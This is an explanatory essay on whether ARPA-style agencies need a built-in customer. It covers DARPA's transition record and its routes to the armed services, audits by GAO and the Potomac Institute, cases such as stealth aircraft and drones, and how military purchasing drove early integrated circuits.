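# Do ARPA-style research agencies need a built-in customer? DARPA, its civilian copies and AI safety research

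## What does a customer do for a research agency?

An ARPA-style agency is a public research funder modelled on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the branch of the US Department of Defense that funds high-risk technology projects. Program managers on fixed terms choose and run the projects, and teams outside the agency do the research. DARPA's best-known results include stealth aircraft and the forerunner of the internet. The United States has since set up similar agencies for intelligence, energy and health.

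DARPA sits in the same department as the Army, Navy and Air Force, which can buy what it develops. A buyer like this, in the agency's own department and with its own purchasing budget, is a built-in customer. DARPA's energy and health copies lack one. Several people who have run or studied these agencies think that DARPA owes much of its record to its customer, and that agencies without one will struggle to get their results into use. The same worry applies to any public funder whose users are elsewhere, including funders of AI safety research.

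### How an ARPA-style agency works

The Department of Defense created DARPA in 1958 in response to the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite the year before. Its task was to make sure that no rival surprised the country that way again. DARPA is small by Pentagon standards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020), it has more than 200 government employees, 100 of them program managers, and spends roughly $3 billion a year. It runs no laboratories of its own. In 2019, companies carried out about two-thirds of the research it paid for, and universities about a sixth.

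DARPA is unusual mainly because of the program manager's job. At the National Science Foundation, a more conventional funder, program managers usually inherit an existing program, put each proposal before a panel of scientists and fund more or less what the panel ranks highest. A DARPA program manager starts a program from scratch by picking a capability that does not exist yet, working backwards to the research that might produce it, and choosing the teams, with or without advice from other scientists. The manager also sets milestones in advance and can end a project that misses them. The job lasts three to five years, and a project typically gets about as long, which is enough to find out whether the idea is feasible. So when a prototype works, DARPA's money for it may be about to run out, and the manager who backed it may be about to leave.

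Congress created the energy agency, ARPA-E, in 2007 and first funded it in 2009, with $400 million from the economic stimulus. Its purpose is to help new energy technologies overcome barriers to their development and use. By 2022 it had put close to $3 billion into 1,270 projects, according to the government-relations firm Lewis-Burke Associates (2022).

President Biden proposed ARPA-H, the health agency, in 2021 to take on the hardest biomedical problems and turn discoveries quickly into treatments. The *Science* editorial *Will ARPA-H work?* (2022) reported that Congress approved it in March 2022 with $1 billion over three years, although the administration had asked for $6.5 billion. Adam Russell, its first acting leader, wrote in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* (2023) that he feared ending up with "all the ARPA window dressing and none of the substance".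 Much of the dispute about civilian ARPAs is over whether a customer is part of that substance.

### Four stages and who pays for them

Bonvillian and Van Atta's *ARPA-E and DARPA* divides the route from idea to military product into four stages, each led by different institutions. The table compares these stages with the Pentagon's budget categories, which match them only roughly.

| Stage | What happens | Who pays | Main budget category |
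|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough research | A team shows that an idea can work | DARPA and the services' own research agencies | 6.1 to 6.3 |
| Prototype and test | Users try a prototype in realistic conditions | The armed services, partly through their laboratories | 6.4 |
| Engineering | Contractors turn the prototype into something a factory can make | The services' development programs | 6.5 |
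| First purchase | A service orders the first units | The services' procurement programs | Procurement, outside the research budget |

A hypothetical sensor that lets helicopter pilots see through dust might begin under 6.1, basic research, with physicists studying how dust scatters infrared light and no product in mind. Under 6.2, applied research, engineers would look for a way to meet a known need, in this case landing in a dust storm, and work out whether it is practical. Category 6.3, advanced technology development, pays for building the components into a prototype and testing it in a field experiment or a simulated environment. Projects in 6.3 are generally at technology readiness level 4, 5 or 6, on a scale from 1 (basic principle observed) to 9 (product proven in real operation). According to the Pentagon's financial rules, which appear at length in the Congressional Research Service's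 *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2022), 6.3 work results in proof of feasibility rather than hardware for the services to use.

Nearly all of DARPA's money falls in those three categories, and the rest covers its own running costs. Category 6.4 pays for testing in a realistic operating environment, such as flying the sensor on an Army helicopter in real dust. Category 6.5 pays for the engineering that prepares the sensor for full production and is held to a formal list of requirements. The Army has to fund both, and it usually assigns the work to a program office. Once the design is ready, the Army buys the sensors with procurement funds.

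The line between 6.3 and 6.4 causes difficulty for DARPA, according to the Congressional Research Service, because a sceptical military service may want to see the kind of trial that DARPA's budget does not cover. The Service contrasts DARPA with leading companies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that these companies keep funding their most disruptive projects through the demonstration stage to win a customer.

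The wait for new money widens the gap. The services write their spending proposals far in advance, senior officials review them, the President sends a budget to Congress, and Congress votes the money. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) puts the time from proposal to funding at almost two years. If the dust sensor passes its last DARPA test in March 2026, the Army can add it to that year's proposals, and new money would arrive in October 2027. By then, DARPA's contract may well have ended and the engineers may have moved on to other work. Pentagon guidance, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The “Valley of Death” and the PPBS in defense technology transition* (2018), gives the likely delay as 18 to 24 months and calls it the valley of death. The term also has a broader meaning, the whole stage when a working prototype is too far along for research money but does not yet attract a buyer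 or investor.

Acquisition Talk, a blog on military purchasing, attributes the delay to a mismatch between two schedules. Decisions to move a technology to the next stage follow events, such as a successful test, while budgets follow the calendar. A project that gets through becomes a program of record, a purchase with its own line in the Pentagon's multi-year budget plan and therefore lasting funding. By the blog's count, 50 or more offices must agree to this, and it proposes that the Pentagon stop budgeting by program. GAO points out that the slow process also gives Congress the information it needs for oversight, so Congress would lose some of that information under the blog's proposal.

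A military service can avoid the wait by requesting the money before the prototype works, but it is unlikely to do so unless someone there already wants the result. Having the buyer in the same department has evidently not made the handover automatic, since the Pentagon also funds programs to help technologies reach military users. In 2013 GAO identified 20 such programs, which had committed about $7.9 billion over three fiscal years.

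### Four functions of a customer

The armed services do several things for DARPA, and another organisation might do only some of them. A customer identifies a problem worth solving, tests prototypes under real conditions, pays for the first units and maintains the product in use.

Identifying a problem includes knowing the constraints on its solution. A pilot could tell the sensor's designers how much extra weight the helicopter can carry and who will have to clean the lens. But the people who set the problem are not always the ones who buy the solution. Bonvillian and Van Atta recount that interest in stealth began in the office of the Secretary of Defense, which wanted a way past Soviet air defences. The Air Force, which would have to fly the aircraft, at first resisted investing in stealth. DARPA's customer is therefore a department whose members disagree and differ in rank.

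Testing under real conditions produces knowledge that a laboratory cannot. When a system is new in kind, nobody knows how well it must perform to be worth having, or how troops would use it. Bonvillian and Van Atta call this "knowledge risk" and consider it a serious obstacle to adoption. In their example, DARPA had finished its proof of concept for long-endurance drones, but the services would not develop the aircraft further. The Secretary of Defense's office therefore used a program it had created in 1993 to give combat units first the Predator and later the Global Hawk. A research agency can do some of this testing itself. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which has funded research for the US intelligence agencies since 2007, spends about a quarter of its budget on independent testing, according to Bonvillian's *IARPA*. He thinks the tests make its technologies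 more acceptable to the agencies it serves.

Someone then has to pay for the first units, which are likely to be more expensive and less reliable than later ones. According to Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of the workstation maker Sun Microsystems, universities placed roughly 80 percent of the company's orders in its first year of business, using money DARPA had given them for the purpose. This did not require any of the armed services to want workstations. First buyers are harder to find in what Bonvillian and Van Atta call a legacy sector, an established industry such as energy, where a new technology must fit existing systems and compete on price from the start.

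One of the customer's four functions is to maintain the product, and a very large part of the Pentagon's research budget goes to something close to this. Category 6.7 pays for upgrades to systems already in the field or approved for full production. In fiscal year 2025 it received $51.8 billion, or 37 percent of the main research and development budget, compared with $18.9 billion for categories 6.1 to 6.3 combined, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Other accounts cover ordinary repairs and upkeep. If the military adopts a technology, the Pentagon can therefore keep funding engineering work on it long after the research contract has ended, whereas a prototype that nobody adopts will go out of date unless someone else funds that work.

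### The argument that civilian agencies are handicapped

Anita Jones, a computer scientist, made the argument in early 2024 in *Getting the Most From New ARPAs*, an *Issues in Science and Technology* forum of letters on the civilian agencies. She oversaw DARPA as the Pentagon's Director of Defense Research and Engineering from 1993 to 1997, according to the University of Virginia's *Anita Jones* page.

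Jones assumes that an ARPA exists to deliver technology that an end customer will use. The customer can adopt only what fits its existing processes, systems and perhaps even its culture, and a program manager cannot judge that fit from technical expertise alone. DARPA learns what will fit in several ways. Military officers who understand technology take assignments at DARPA and then return to their own branch. The services share the cost of some projects, and they often run their own evaluations of how effective a DARPA prototype is. This cooperation is easier, she writes, because DARPA and its customer belong to the same department. It probably also helps with the budget problem, since a service that has put money into a project, or has an officer just back from DARPA, has some reason to plan for the result.

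ARPA-E and ARPA-H are further from their users. Utilities and private companies, not the Department of Energy, deliver electric power and appliances. On Jones's account, the Department of Health and Human Services likewise leaves the delivery of health care to the medical industry. Both agencies therefore have to learn about customers their departments do not control, from large firms to individual patients and householders.

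This argument is mostly about the knowledge needed to identify the problem and test the prototype, and Jones says little about who pays for the first units or maintains the product afterwards. She therefore proposes only that civilian ARPAs need management processes and structures that make an adoptable result more likely. Bonvillian and Van Atta worry more about money. They point out that purchases by the armed services have often given DARPA's technologies their first market, and that ARPA-E has no counterpart to the services in its own department. The president of the firm Science Advisors, who helped to propose ARPA-H, argued similarly in a companion forum, *Issues in Science and Technology*'s *Embracing Intelligible Failure*, but conceded that DARPA and IARPA have trouble with commercialization despite their "built-in federal customers".

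IARPA is an ARPA copy whose customers are the intelligence agencies. It involves them when a program manager first pitches a program, and again when it reviews proposals and progress. Bonvillian reports that, according to IARPA's director, 70 percent of programs past their midpoint had passed at least one technology to an intelligence agency. One technology per program is a low bar, and the figure is the agency's own, but it suggests that the customer does not have to be the military. Having possible customers nearby was not enough for the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency, which Congress authorised in 2002. Its department had many possible users, including the Coast Guard and the border agencies, but it folded the new agency into a conventional budget and policy office, and much of the early staff left in frustration.

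Others doubt that the handicap is permanent. The chief executive of Speculative Technologies, a private organisation modelled on ARPA, argues in *A Focus on Diffusion Capacity* (*Issues in Science and Technology*) that new agencies can adapt the design to their own field. His example is ARPA-E, whose "tech to market" advisers work with program managers on how an invention will reach users.

The strongest case against research agencies without customers contains three claims, any of which could be true even if the other two are false.

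One claim is that military buying caused DARPA's success. The Potomac Institute counted more than 120 DARPA products or technologies in fielded military systems over forty years. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) examined ten DARPA programs and found that demand for the planned technology was among the most important reasons results reached users, and that this demand generally existed from the start. But ten programs is a small sample, GAO counted commercial as well as military demand, and early demand may simply be a sign of a good idea. DARPA also describes a second route, in which a technology goes first to the civilian sector, where commercial forces improve it and lower its cost, and enters military systems later. Crediting the Pentagon's purchasing would therefore require evidence that DARPA's successes depended on it.

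ARPA-E has no equivalent to DARPA's built-in customer if that means a single buyer in the same department. But different organizations could perform the four functions. For example, a utility might test a battery, the Pentagon might buy the first hundred, and a manufacturer might maintain them. The question for civilian agencies is then whether someone performs each function early enough to influence the research.

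The remaining claim is that the results of civilian agencies therefore go unused. Whether they do depends on what counts as a transition, the passage of a research result from the agency that funded it to an organisation that will develop, buy or use it. GAO's 2015 review of DARPA covered only transitions to military users. According to GAO, three Pentagon under secretaries signed a memorandum in August 2022 that also counts transfers to industry and other government agencies. Under this broader definition, a battery counts as a success as soon as a start-up takes it over, even if nobody ever buys one.

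## How do DARPA's prototypes reach the military, and how often?

In a catalogue of its own successes, DARPA (1997) said its record is usually measured by whether its technologies reach US forces. By that measure it considered itself phenomenally successful for its size, although it conceded that new capabilities had been slow to enter service. The catalogue omits failed programs, so it does not show how often DARPA's work finds a military user.

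Four years later the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies examined this under a contract with DARPA. Its report, *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson 2001), counted a transition whenever a DARPA product became part of equipment that the armed services use, or part of a major program to develop such equipment. This is narrower than the Pentagon's 2022 definition, because a transfer to a company did not count by itself.

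### Three routes to the armed services

About 60 percent of the DARPA products that reached the military in the 1990s went straight to a service's purchasing organisation. The company that had built the prototype usually did the selling but invested little or none of its own money, and the service paid for the remaining work. The Javelin anti-tank missile entered the Army's inventory this way in 1994. DARPA had funded its infrared seeker technology and the idea of attacking tanks from above. The Army had wanted such a weapon and took part early on, but its missile command preferred a competing design. DARPA and its contractors prevailed after a shoot-off.

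Another 30 percent of products reached the military through industry. A company put substantial money of its own into developing the DARPA product, often for civilian customers as well, and then sold it to the military. One example is a type of infrared sensor that works without cryogenic cooling, which makes it light and cheap enough for an individual soldier to carry. An Army laboratory began the research, and some of its staff moved to DARPA in the late 1980s to continue it. The Army wanted the sensors, but military budgets fell after the Cold War and the companies involved became less willing to carry on. DARPA then used its Technology Reinvestment Project, a program for technologies with both military and civilian uses, to help them open a civilian market. Commercial sales reached about 3,000 units in 1997, and Cadillac offered the sensor as an option on one of its 2000 models. In Richardson's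 judgment, the Army's demand alone would not have kept the development going.

The remaining 10 percent went first to one of the services' own laboratories, which developed the technology further before a purchasing program took it up. SPEAKeasy, a radio whose software let it do the work of several radios, took this route, but its funding was insecure. It performed very well in a military exercise in April 1996, but six months later a new DARPA director decided to leave the field and withdrew the last thirty months of funding. The Army had not budgeted for the radio, and the Air Force wanted a finished product rather than a technology, although one of its laboratories eventually agreed to continue the work on a small budget. At a retirement ceremony, the DARPA program manager happened to mention SPEAKeasy to someone from the Secretary of Defense's office, who set up a working group. In late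 1997 the Pentagon in effect told all the services to adopt a radio design based largely on SPEAKeasy. The Navy was the first service to buy, though it had paid nothing towards the research.

Products that went through industry had the highest average impact, and those that went through laboratories had the lowest. This ranking is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because Richardson's team assigned the scores themselves. A product received one point for any successful transition, two for widespread or important use, and three if it dramatically changed how a service operates. No product of the 1990s scored three, so each route's average depends only on the share of its products that scored two rather than one. Richardson acknowledged that the scale also favours products with a civilian market, because companies try to sell as widely as they can.

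The successful products were usually technologically mature by the time they left DARPA. Nearly 90 percent of those from the 1990s had reached at least technology readiness level 6, which means someone had demonstrated a prototype in realistic conditions. This is at or above the top of the range for the advanced technology work DARPA normally funds. About three-quarters entered service as components or technologies inside a larger system, as the dust sensor would in a helicopter the Army already flies.

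Richardson's team attributed about 74 percent of the 1990s products mainly to demand pull, in which innovation begins with someone who wants to buy the result. The alternative is technology push, in which research comes before any buyer has asked for it. But the team did not collect the decade's failures, which may have had interested customers just as often. It also classed stealth, the M-16 rifle and the internet as technology push, so DARPA might have missed some of its most famous results if it had waited for customers.

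### How many programs succeed?

Richardson's team documented 124 unclassified transitions over DARPA's first forty years, about 50 of them in the 1990s. They reported a forty-year average of 1.6 a year, but their total works out to about three a year, the figure the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies gives in its summary of the study. DARPA received roughly $60 billion (in 2001 dollars) over the period, or nearly $500 million for each documented transition.

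The list is certainly incomplete. It omits classified products, and former DARPA employees thought there had been perhaps one of these every two years. Companies often sold a product to the military without mentioning DARPA's part in it. DARPA also kept poor records, and Richardson suspected this was partly deliberate, because Congress had misread such numbers in the past.

Estimating a program's chances of success requires counting failures as well as successes, so the team followed 18 programs that DARPA had begun in 1991. Twelve of them (67 percent) produced a transition. The team expected commercial projects at a similar stage to succeed 18 to 25 percent of the time.

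The 1991 group included some unusually favourable cases. Five of the programs were insertion programs, whose main purpose was to get a technology into use, and four were consortia, in which companies shared the cost and so had a reason to avoid projects that were unlikely to succeed. Seven of these nine programs succeeded (78 percent), compared with five of the other nine (56 percent). The lower rate is still more than double the commercial benchmark, but one more failure would have reduced it to 44 percent. The 1991 products also scored lower for impact than those of the decade as a whole, and Richardson thought that DARPA may have taken fewer risks than usual that year.

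The benchmark is also open to question. It came from a 1997 article on commercial product development, which gave a success rate for each stage from raw idea to launch. The rate was 11 percent for what the article called significant developments, 25 percent for major developments and 59 percent for products that launched. Richardson placed DARPA's programs between significant and major developments. But an insertion program, which exists to get a technology into use, might belong closer to launch, and DARPA's record would then look good rather than extraordinary.

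The comparison also defines success differently for the two sides. A company needs paying customers, whereas DARPA received credit as soon as a service adopted its product into a major development program, even if the service later cancelled the program and no soldier ever used the product. When the team looked closely at 1991, they found twice as many transitions from that year's programs as they had on their earlier list. They took this as a sign that DARPA undercounts its successes, which is plausible, but the 67 percent also comes from an unusually determined search, which may have raised it.

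DARPA paid for this study, and its official in charge of the contract contributed ideas and information. There is no sign that this changed the numbers, and Richardson's team pointed out several of the weaknesses. Still, the 67 percent figure is best read as a generous estimate for one small group of programs that began more than thirty years ago.

### The 2015 audit

Richardson recommended that DARPA set up a better system for recording its transitions. Fourteen years later, GAO reviewed the 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. It concluded that DARPA had had some success in getting technology to military users, but the records were still too inconsistent to calculate a reliable transition rate. Even a reliable rate would not have been comparable with the 67 percent, because GAO started with successfully completed programs, whereas Richardson's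 team started with programs that had just begun, some of which failed.

Part of the trouble was that the Pentagon had no standard definition of a transition, so each agency could choose its own. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) described a DARPA project on biofouling, the growth of algae and barnacles on ships' hulls. DARPA counted it as a transition because it had gone on to further development, while GAO counted it as a failure to transition because the program's funding had ended. Both descriptions may be accurate, but in a sample of ten, reclassifying one project changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

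GAO drew its ten cases at random and looked for what the successful ones had in common. Besides demand, it identified a link to a research area in which DARPA had a sustained interest, close work with the organisations that might take over the technology, and success in achieving clearly defined technical goals. Demand and sustained interest were generally present from the start. Close work with those organisations and technical success came once a program was under way, so a program manager has more influence over them.

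According to GAO, DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority and left it largely to program managers, who received little training in it. A manager may run ten to fifteen projects at once, by Richardson's account, and a successor has less reason to care how they turn out. One complaint from companies in the Technology Reinvestment Project was that "the new guy was more interested in his start-up program". DARPA also rarely took part in the Pentagon's special programs for moving technology into use, because it found their requirements hard to meet within the three to five years its own programs last.

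GAO recommended that DARPA's leaders assess each program's transition plan during their regular reviews, give managers more training, and publish more technical data from completed programs. The Pentagon rejected the recommendation on data and agreed only in part with the other two. It replied that the director already discussed transition during reviews and that short, tailored training suited managers who would soon leave. DARPA moved its transition staff into the director's office, but in June 2018 its representative told GAO that it planned no further action. GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

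DARPA has a reasonable argument for treating transition as a secondary goal. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned in 1999 that DARPA should not require a military service to endorse or fund a program at the outset, because high-risk work would seldom get that support. If that is right, favouring programs with early demand would probably raise the transition rate, but partly by excluding the high-risk projects that DARPA exists to fund.

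### When the services resist

Some of DARPA's best-known results reached the military against the wishes of the service that had to buy them. The Army rejected the light rifle that became the M-16. DARPA did not help design it, but in 1961 it bought 1,000 of the rifles for trials in Vietnam, at a cost of about $500,000, with good results. In 1963 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara stopped production of the rifle the Army preferred and used the money to buy the new one.

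The F-117A stealth aircraft began with a bargain between senior officials. DARPA's director, George Heilmeier, refused to build a test aircraft without the Air Force's backing, since only the Air Force could turn it into a weapon. The Air Force expected a stealthy aircraft to perform poorly in other respects and cared more about the fighter that became the F-16. Malcolm Currie, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, took the matter to General David Jones, the Air Force chief of staff. According to Cheney and Van Atta's *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, Currie and Jones agreed that the Air Force would support the project as long as the money did not come out of its existing programs.

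The test aircraft flew successfully in 1977. William Perry, who had succeeded Currie, immediately started a program to buy an operational version, skipping the usual development and prototyping stage. He also chaired the panel that supervised the work, according to *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Lippitz and colleagues, 2003), a study that DARPA commissioned. The first F-117A arrived in 1981, and the Air Force had deployed 59 by 1990. By DARPA's count, F-117As flew 1,271 missions in the 1991 Gulf War without a loss.

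Long-endurance drones had no such sponsor for most of the 1980s. Abraham Karem, an aircraft designer, took his idea for one to DARPA in 1978. A program manager turned him down, but the director overruled the decision and paid for the work from his own office's funds. Karem's drone, Amber, flew in 1986. A year later the program passed to the Navy, which had other priorities, and Congress moved all military drone development into a joint office. There the Army and Navy pursued short-range drones that suited the way they already fought. Amber lost its funding, and Karem's company went bankrupt and changed hands. He continued the design in a simpler version for export, and some of these drones went to Turkey and the CIA.

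The Gulf War showed how poorly US commanders could watch a large battlefield from the air. An enlarged version of Karem's export drone became the Predator. Under the 1993 program for trying out prototypes with combat units, it reached users within six months, and it was flying over Bosnia about a year after its first flight. Larry Lynn, a senior Pentagon official, persuaded DARPA to manage the larger Global Hawk because he doubted that the services could keep its price to the target of $10 million per aircraft. US forces used both drones in Afghanistan while they were still officially prototypes.

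Cheney and Van Atta describe the Predator as a case of technology push becoming demand pull. The services had issued no formal requirement for the aircraft they received, but commanders wanted more once they had used it. A survey of customers in 1987 would have found little demand for long-endurance drones and would have been a poor guide to their value.

A willing service could also ruin a project. In the 1970s the Army turned one of DARPA's small drones into a program called Aquila. The Army's branches argued over which would own the drone and kept adding requirements until the cost had risen almost tenfold. The Army gave up in 1987. The Secretary of the Navy had already ordered an Israeli version of the same DARPA design in 1985. The Army later fielded it too, and it flew nearly 300 missions at the start of the Gulf War.

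Pressure from above was not always enough, either. Perry, who had pushed the F-117A through, also ordered the Navy to pay for research on a stealthy ship, *Sea Shadow*, although the Navy's leaders did not want it. He protected their other shipbuilding money, much as Currie had done for the Air Force. The ship did very well in two years of tests, but when the next administration reduced funding for a destroyer, the Navy's leaders suspected that the money was going to *Sea Shadow* and stopped investing in it. DARPA's 1997 catalogue nevertheless lists the ship among its transitions to the Navy.

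DARPA's later Arsenal Ship, which would have carried many missiles and a very small crew, did have a supporter at the top of the Navy. Admiral Mike Boorda, the chief of naval operations, had turned to DARPA because he doubted the Navy could develop a ship that threatened the role of its aircraft carriers. After he died, the Navy reduced the project to a technology demonstration, Congress cut the funding, and the Secretary of the Navy cancelled it.

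Van Atta and colleagues compared the F-117A and the drones with Assault Breaker, a DARPA system for destroying tanks far behind enemy lines. In a December 1982 test, one of its missiles released five small guided weapons above five tanks, and the weapons hit every tank. The services later fielded some parts of the system, including a radar aircraft and a missile, but never the combined system.

| | F-117A | Drones | Assault Breaker |
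|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Clear and urgent | Several, with different needs | Changed during development |
| Competition with existing weapons | None, since existing aircraft could not do the job | Some overlap | Threatened a core mission of large weapons |
| Services | One | One for each type of drone | Army and Air Force together |
| Contractors | One | One for each type of drone | Several for each part |
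| Secrecy | Very high | Mixed | Open |
| Timing | Decision to buy within one administration | Successful once top officials gave their support | Demonstration finished after the first decision-makers had left |

Three cases are too few to show which of these six differences mattered most, and the researchers chose prominent programs rather than a random sample. Still, the F-117A, Predator and M-16 fit the same pattern, since each needed someone senior enough to overrule the service or pay for its cooperation. DARPA could find such a person because it and its reluctant customers answered to the same Secretary of Defense. The Secretary of Energy has no comparable authority over an electric utility that declines to buy a battery.

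### The second valley of death

GAO's 2015 review appears to be the most recent public attempt to calculate a transition rate for DARPA as a whole. More figures exist for the Pentagon programs that help technologies reach users. GAO found in 2013 that these programs reported an average transition rate of more than 70 percent. But about a quarter of the projects had gone to organisations such as test centres for further development, and most of the programs did not track what happened to a technology afterwards.

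The Rapid Innovation Fund, which Congress created in 2011, is an example. When GAO checked 44 of its completed projects in 2015, half had reached a purchasing program or another user. In *What the DoW's Accelerated Research for Transition Program Actually has to Prove*, the blogger Dolan gives a later figure of 57 percent, from the Pentagon's own assessment of 670 awards worth $1.4 billion. He also reports that the Navy had put 40 percent of its projects into use within five years. The fund supported relatively mature technology, often with a military user already committed, so DARPA's riskier programs would probably do worse. Despite these results, the Pentagon let the fund lapse in 2020.

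The Pentagon has since changed some of its buying methods. Since 2022, the Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies program has provided money to buy products that are ready for production. According to Dolan, a product needs a sponsor in one of the services, and the aim is to move it towards a program of record within one or two years. The funding helps with the first units, but it does not help an inventor whom every service has turned away.

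According to the think tank CNAS (2026), more flexible contracts and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into military use, have also narrowed the gap between prototype and production. But the most successful new defence companies now face a second valley of death, between early production and a program of record. Pentagon officials can choose to buy tens of millions of dollars' worth of their equipment one year without committing to buy any the next. A program of record would bring them $100 million or more over several years. If the maker of the dust sensor sold the Army $20 million worth in 2026, it would have to decide whether to build a larger factory without knowing if the Army would buy any in 2027.

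This matters most for products that go through industry, because the company has invested its own money and needs enough sales to recover it. The Reagan Foundation's *NSIB Report Card* (2026), an annual assessment of the organisations and companies behind US defence innovation, also lists unclear paths to programs of record among the problems it has recently found.

The under secretary for research and engineering, who holds Perry's old title, has limited power to make the services fund a prototype. GAO noted in its 2026 review that the office has no legal authority to certify the services' budgets. If the Army leaves the dust sensor out of its spending plan, the under secretary can object, but the Army can send the plan forward without the office's approval.

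## Did the Pentagon's buying cause DARPA's success?

If success means that the armed services use a technology, military buying caused DARPA's success by definition, since no product enters service unless the Pentagon pays for it. It is harder to tell whether military buying caused DARPA's effect on the wider economy, especially in computing, which accounts for much of the agency's reputation. Missile and space programs bought most of the early integrated circuits, and a large industry followed, but the internet and the computer workstation grew mainly through universities, start-ups and private investors.

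### Integrated circuits and the missile programs

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many transistors and other components on one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first one in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor saw how to make them in quantity. At first, private companies showed little interest. Early chips were slow, and each replaced only a handful of components but cost many times as much as the separate transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. Slomovic's *Anteing Up* (1988) reports that IBM was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company in 1960, but decided against using chips in its new 360 series of computers.

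Missile and spacecraft designers cared more about weight and power than about price. In 1961 Texas Instruments built a demonstration computer for the Air Force that used 587 chips in place of 8,500 transistors and other parts. NASA announced in 1962 that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo spacecraft would use chips. Soon after, the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile. The website History of Computer Communications credits the Apollo and Minuteman II computers with driving the chip market through 1964.

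The table gives sales of American chips in the first seven years. Slomovic takes the figures from the economist John Tilton, who had to estimate the government's purchases up to 1964.

| Year | Total sales ($ million) | Government purchases ($ million) | Other purchases ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
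| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Government agencies bought $54 million of the $61 million worth of chips sold in the first three years. Their purchases kept rising after that, but other customers' purchases rose much faster, from $6 million in 1964 to $197 million in 1968. The exact shares are uncertain. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) reproduces a different series, which puts the government's share in 1965 at 55 percent, compared with 72 percent in the first series. In both series, the government was almost the only buyer at first and a minority buyer by the end of the decade.

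### How volume lowered the cost

Manufacturers make chips on thin silicon wafers, each of which holds several hundred copies of the same circuit. Processing a wafer costs roughly the same regardless of what share of the copies work. The cost of a working chip therefore depends heavily on that share, called the yield.

Slomovic gives typical yields from the 1970s. For a new product, 70 percent got through wafer processing, 20 percent of those passed the first electrical test, 85 percent of the remainder survived assembly, and 75 percent of those passed the final test. Together, these give an overall yield of about 9 percent, compared with about 26 percent for a mature product. With 300 circuits on each wafer, a manufacturer would get about 27 working chips per wafer at first and 78 once the product matured. If the cost per wafer stayed the same, the cost per chip would fall by about two-thirds.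 Larger wafers and cheaper assembly reduced the cost per chip further.

Manufacturers improved their yields largely by making more chips and finding out what went wrong. According to Tilton, whom Mowery cites, production costs fell by 20 to 30 percent each time the total number of devices ever made doubled. At that rate, a device that cost $50 to make would cost between $1.40 and $5.40 after ten doublings, when total output had grown about a thousandfold. Prices also fell quickly, and by November 1965 a simple Fairchild chip cost 99 cents, according to Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965).

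An order for missile computers paid for chips that were too expensive for anyone else, and filling the order made the next chips cheaper. Mowery argues that military volume reduced costs enough to create strong commercial demand. The size of the effect is hard to measure because total output rises over time, and some of the improvement probably came from new manufacturing methods that companies would have developed anyway.

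The government did more than place large orders. According to Slomovic, it paid companies as work progressed instead of waiting for delivery, and military users sent back detailed reports on how the chips performed. The military also worried that a chip's only manufacturer might fail to deliver, so it required a second source, another American company that could make an identical product. This meant companies had to share their designs and manufacturing knowledge with competitors.

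### Did buying matter more than research money?

The armed services also paid for research on smaller electronics, with much worse results. In the early 1950s the Navy spent about $5 million on Tinkertoy, a project to shrink circuits and automate their assembly. Tinkertoy worked, but transistors had made it obsolete by the time the project finished. The Army spent $26 million on a different approach between 1957 and 1963, and the Air Force backed another, which it called molecular electronics. The integrated circuit did not fit into any of these programs.

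Kilby invented the chip without government money, although Texas Instruments knew that the military wanted something like it. The Air Force later gave the company a $1.15 million contract to design and make circuits for particular tasks. Mowery compares the prospect of large military orders to a prize, because it led Texas Instruments to invest its own money in a product that would meet military requirements. The failed research programs may still have been useful. Slomovic suggests that companies could tell a buyer was waiting because all the services were paying for work on the problem.

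Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, also conclude that government demand did more for the industry than government research contracts. They compare established electronics companies with newer ones such as Texas Instruments. In 1959 the established companies received 78 percent of the government's research money for semiconductors but made only 37 percent of sales. The newer companies received the other 22 percent but made 69 percent of sales to the military.

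That is probably right, but the comparison is not a fair test of buying against research funding. The newer companies made 63 percent of all semiconductor sales that year, so the military was only slightly more willing to buy from them than other customers were. Government agencies also spent about $180 million on semiconductors in 1959, but gave companies only about $16 million for research. Spending eleven times as much on purchases would likely have a larger effect even if a dollar of research funding did just as much good.

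Japan's experience suggests that a transistor industry could grow without a military buyer. Makers of portable radios bought about two-thirds of the transistors Japan produced in 1957 and 1958, and the country exported more semiconductors than it imported until 1968. But Japanese companies had specialised in germanium transistors, while the US military wanted silicon ones, which work over a wider range of temperatures. Silicon also turned out to be the better material for chips, and as it replaced germanium, Japan's transistor imports grew by 45 percent a year.

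European companies had no large military or computer market at home, and they came to depend on foreign suppliers for silicon transistors and chips. This fits the view that military buying mattered, but Europe's research funding was different too. According to work that Mowery quotes, British and other European research contracts were smaller and less closely tied to commercial development than American ones. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of missing customers from the effect of weaker research programs.

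Slomovic considers the possibility that chips would have arrived a few years later without the government. Telephone exchanges and commercial computers were becoming so large that their makers would eventually have needed something smaller and more reliable than separate transistors. She doubts anyone can settle the question, because new uses and better chips encouraged each other.

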